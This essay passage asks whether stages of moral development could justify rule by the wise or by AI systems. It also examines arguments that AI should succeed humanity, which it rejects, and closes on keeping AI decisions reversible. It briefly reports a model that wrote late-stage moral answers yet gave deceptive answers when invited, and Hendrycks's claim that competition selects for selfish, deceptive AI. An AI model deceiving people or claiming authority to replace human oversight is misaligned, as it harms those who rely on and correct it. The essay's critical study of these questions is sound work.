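For example, suppose half of a country's adults rent their homes and half own them, and a stage test passes 5% of the renters and 10% of the owners. Owners then make up two-thirds of those who pass. If 80% of each group support housing policies that favour their own group, 60% of the people in power will side with the owners, although the country is evenly split.

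The country could correct this by giving more weight to the renters who passed, and it could do the same for age, sex and region. Estlund argues that some biases would remain because nobody had thought to look for them. Stage tests are particularly prone to this problem. Snarey's review found no Stage 5 reasoning in tribal and village societies, so a government of Stage 5 reasoners would have had no members from any of them.

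### The reply from defenders of rule by the competent

Jason Brennan's *Against Democracy* (2016) has the best answer to Estlund, because it doesn't rely on the third claim, that the wise have a right to rule. Brennan asks what makes incompetent voters the boss, since they too exercise power over people who never agreed to it. If jurors in a murder trial ignored the evidence and convicted the defendant on a whim, he would have no duty to accept the verdict. Brennan infers that people have a right not to be subject to incompetent decisions.

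He also proposes a way to deal with biased selection. Everyone votes, answers questions about their background and takes a short quiz on basic political facts. Statisticians then estimate how the same population, with the same mix of backgrounds, would have voted if it had known the quiz answers.

The jury example shows that democratic decisions also need a justification. The proposal is less successful, because somebody has to write the quiz and the statisticians can correct only for the characteristics they recorded, so Estlund's hidden biases remain. Besides producing decisions, elections also let people remove a government without fighting it.

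Even if Brennan is right, his argument doesn't help someone who claims authority on the basis of a stage. The jurors in his example failed because they ignored the evidence in that trial, and being at Stage 6 would not have made up for that. The competence he cares about is specific to the decision, and he proposes to test it with questions about politics.

### What follows for a person and for an AI

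Maria's company may consider her moral reasoning when it puts her in charge of redundancies, but her authority comes from the appointment. It covers redundancies and lasts until the board ends it. Before the appointment, Paul had no duty to obey her, although he might have been wise to ask her advice.

The same holds for the company that lets an AI system make payments. The company owns the money and can delegate decisions about it to a person, an AI or a simple program. A city that wants an AI to allocate public housing is in a different position because the applicants haven't delegated the decision. They can reasonably ask why the AI's decision should bind them, and a Stage 6 score is a poor justification when experts disagree about what the score means for a model.

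Biased selection is also a worse problem here. If developers choose models by how much raters approve of their answers, the raters' blind spots will affect every copy. Ten housing officers make different mistakes, so an appeal to another officer can correct some of them, but another copy of the same model will probably repeat the first decision.

Brennan's argument could still favour the AI. Suppose human officers wrongly refuse 6% of eligible applicants and the system wrongly refuses 2%. Among 10,000 eligible applicants, the officers would refuse 600 and the system would refuse 200. Anyone who insists on human decisions should have to justify the 400 extra refusals to the people affected. An elected council could reasonably use the system, publish its error rates and let applicants appeal to a person. This case for the AI depends only on its record with housing applications, so it would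 be just as strong if the system scored at Stage 2 on every dilemma.

### Whether anyone could matter more than a person

Philosophers usually use "moral status" to mean what others owe a being for its own sake. Most people think a mouse has some moral status and a person has much more. The question is whether anything could have higher status than persons, as persons have higher status than mice.

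Allen Buchanan, in *Moral Status and Human Enhancement* (2009), is sceptical that enhanced people would have a higher moral status. He argues that a person's status depends on meeting a threshold, such as being able to respond to moral reasons and be accountable to others. Anyone above the threshold has full status, and exceeding it by more adds nothing. John Rawls had earlier compared this kind of equality to points inside a circle, which are all equally inside, however close to the centre. Buchanan thought it more realistic to worry that enhanced people would come to regard everyone else as inferior, or would run society in ways that others could not take part in.

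Nicholas Agar replied in 2013 that there might be beings with a higher moral status than ours. If a sheep matters more than a stone, and a person more than a sheep, it would be a remarkable coincidence for the series to end with us. He argued that creating beings who matter more than we do would be wrong because they might be justified in sacrificing ordinary people for their own benefit.

Agar may be right that higher moral status is possible, but an extra stage of adult development is unlikely to confer it. Adults at Kohlberg's Stages 3, 4 and 5 can all give reasons, make promises and take the blame, and they differ from each other far less than any of them differs from a sheep. Kohlberg denied that his theory graded people's worth. Using it that way would also contradict his Stage 6, at which people think that every individual is owed the same respect. Thinking that a life is worth more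 because of someone's status is typical of Stage 1.

Wilber is less egalitarian. In *Sex, Ecology, Spirituality* (1995) he recommends that people "protect and promote the greatest depth for the greatest span". Depth is the number of levels something contains, and span is how many such things there are. He uses the principle mainly to explain why an ape matters more than a plant. But if stages of development are levels too, the principle implies that a person at Turquoise has more value than one at Blue. To avoid this, Wilber would have to add a threshold like Buchanan's.

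An AI might matter more than a person for reasons that have nothing to do with stages. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom discuss two in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). A "super-beneficiary" would get far more well-being than a human from the same resources, perhaps because it ran faster, cost less to keep alive or felt more intense pleasure. A "super-patient" would have higher moral status than a human. If the aim is to maximise total well-being, it would then seem best to give super-beneficiaries everything. Shulman and Bostrom note that giving them 99.99% of resources and humans 0.01% would be almost as good on this view, and could also be very good for humans if digital minds made the world extremely rich. They warn against both mistreating digital minds and giving way to them too readily.

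These arguments apply only to an AI that has experiences or interests, and a moral dilemma test doesn't measure either. A system could write perfect Stage 6 answers without feeling anything, and if a system that feels pain gave Stage 2 answers, its pain would be no less important.

### AI as humanity's successor

Some writers attribute both authority and greater moral worth to advanced AI, and conclude that it should eventually take humanity's place. In 1988, the roboticist Hans Moravec called intelligent machines humanity's "mind children". Daniel Faggella, who hosts a podcast about AI, now argues for building a "worthy successor", an AI so capable and morally valuable that people would gladly let it run the government and determine the future of life.

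The most prominent current advocate is Richard Sutton, who shared the Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning. He argued in a 2023 talk, and again in a 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, that succession is inevitable. His reasons are that no single body controls what humanity does, that researchers will eventually work out how intelligence functions and won't stop at the human level, and that the most intelligent agents will gain the most resources and power over time. Sutton also thinks people should be proud of this, because he sees it as part of the universe's progression from stars to planets to life, and now to an age of designed things.

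Even if every step of the forecast were correct, it would not justify the pride. It would show who will have power, and conquerors have often had power without deserving it. Thomas Huxley, a biologist and Darwin's best-known defender, argued in an 1893 lecture that if the climate grew cold enough, the fittest survivors might be lichens and microscopic algae. Evolution favours whatever reproduces in the circumstances, whether or not it is an advance.

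Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, argues from evolution to a much gloomier conclusion than Sutton's. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), he argues that competing companies will keep the systems that gain the most influence, and that this selection tends to produce selfish and deceptive behaviour. Bostrom has raised another possibility, a technologically advanced civilisation in which nobody is conscious, which he compares to a Disneyland without children.

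The table separates the premises that depend on ranking minds or ages by development from those that don't.

| Argument | Main premise | Does it need a developmental ranking? |
|---|---|---|
| Sutton's forecast | The most intelligent agents end up with the most power | No, only a prediction about power |
| Sutton's pride in succession | The age of designed things is an advance on the age of life | Yes |
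| Faggella's worthy successor | An AI with a wider range of powers could deserve to replace us | Yes |
| Super-beneficiaries | Some digital minds would get more well-being from the same resources | No |
| Super-patients | Some mental capacity gives a status above that of persons | Only if stages measure that capacity |
| Wilber's principle | Whatever has more depth deserves more protection | Yes |

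Hall would have recognised the premises that need a ranking. He thought that humanity as a whole was in its adolescence and was evolving towards "a more permanent form". But adolescents survive becoming adults, whereas if an AI replaced humanity, no human would have grown up. Moral worth also differs from authority. A two-year-old has the same worth as an adult, but that does not entitle her to set her own bedtime. Likewise, even if AI systems came to matter more than people, that would be a reason to share resources with them, but it would not entitle them to govern us.

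### Who does the assessing, and who can take the power back

Any system that gives power to people at late stages needs someone to decide who they are, and the power to decide can be abused. From 1890, Mississippi let officials reject would-be voters who couldn't read a section of the state constitution or give a "reasonable interpretation" of it. The officials judged what was reasonable, and they used this discretion to exclude Black citizens until Congress intervened in the 1960s.

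If only people at a late stage of development can recognise that stage, as Wilber argues against his critics, then only they can appoint assessors, and the first assessor must have been self-appointed. Many current assessors also earn their living from training and certification, which gives them a financial incentive to find several more levels of development.

People who are rewarded for reaching a late stage also learn to sound as if they had reached it. Emler's right-wing students could raise their scores by playing a role, even though they had nothing to gain from it. If a promotion or a vote depended on the score, coaching companies would soon sell lists of suitable phrases. Developers can train a model to sound late-stage far more thoroughly than a company can coach a person. Endo's larger Llama model learned to write answers close to Stage 6 but still gave deceptive answers most of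 the time when invited to.

Mistakes in choosing leaders are tolerable if others can reverse them. Suppose that an assessment identifies a good ruler 90% of the time. A good one improves matters by 1 unit a year over a 20-year term. A bad one does 10 units of damage a year until someone removes him after $t$ years. The expected value of the appointment is

$$V = 0.9 \times 1 \times 20 \;-\; 0.1 \times 10 \times t = 18 - t$$

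The assessment is equally accurate in both cases, but the appointment is worth 17 units on average if others can remove a bad ruler after one year, and −2 if nobody can remove him for the full 20 years.

With an AI system, $t$ can grow without anyone deciding to increase it. A city that hands its housing decisions to a model may let its experienced officers go, and after a few years nobody will remember how to do the work by hand. To keep $t$ small, the city could have people decide a random sample of applications every month, keep enough trained staff to take over the rest, and give the power to suspend the system to a body that doesn't depend on it.
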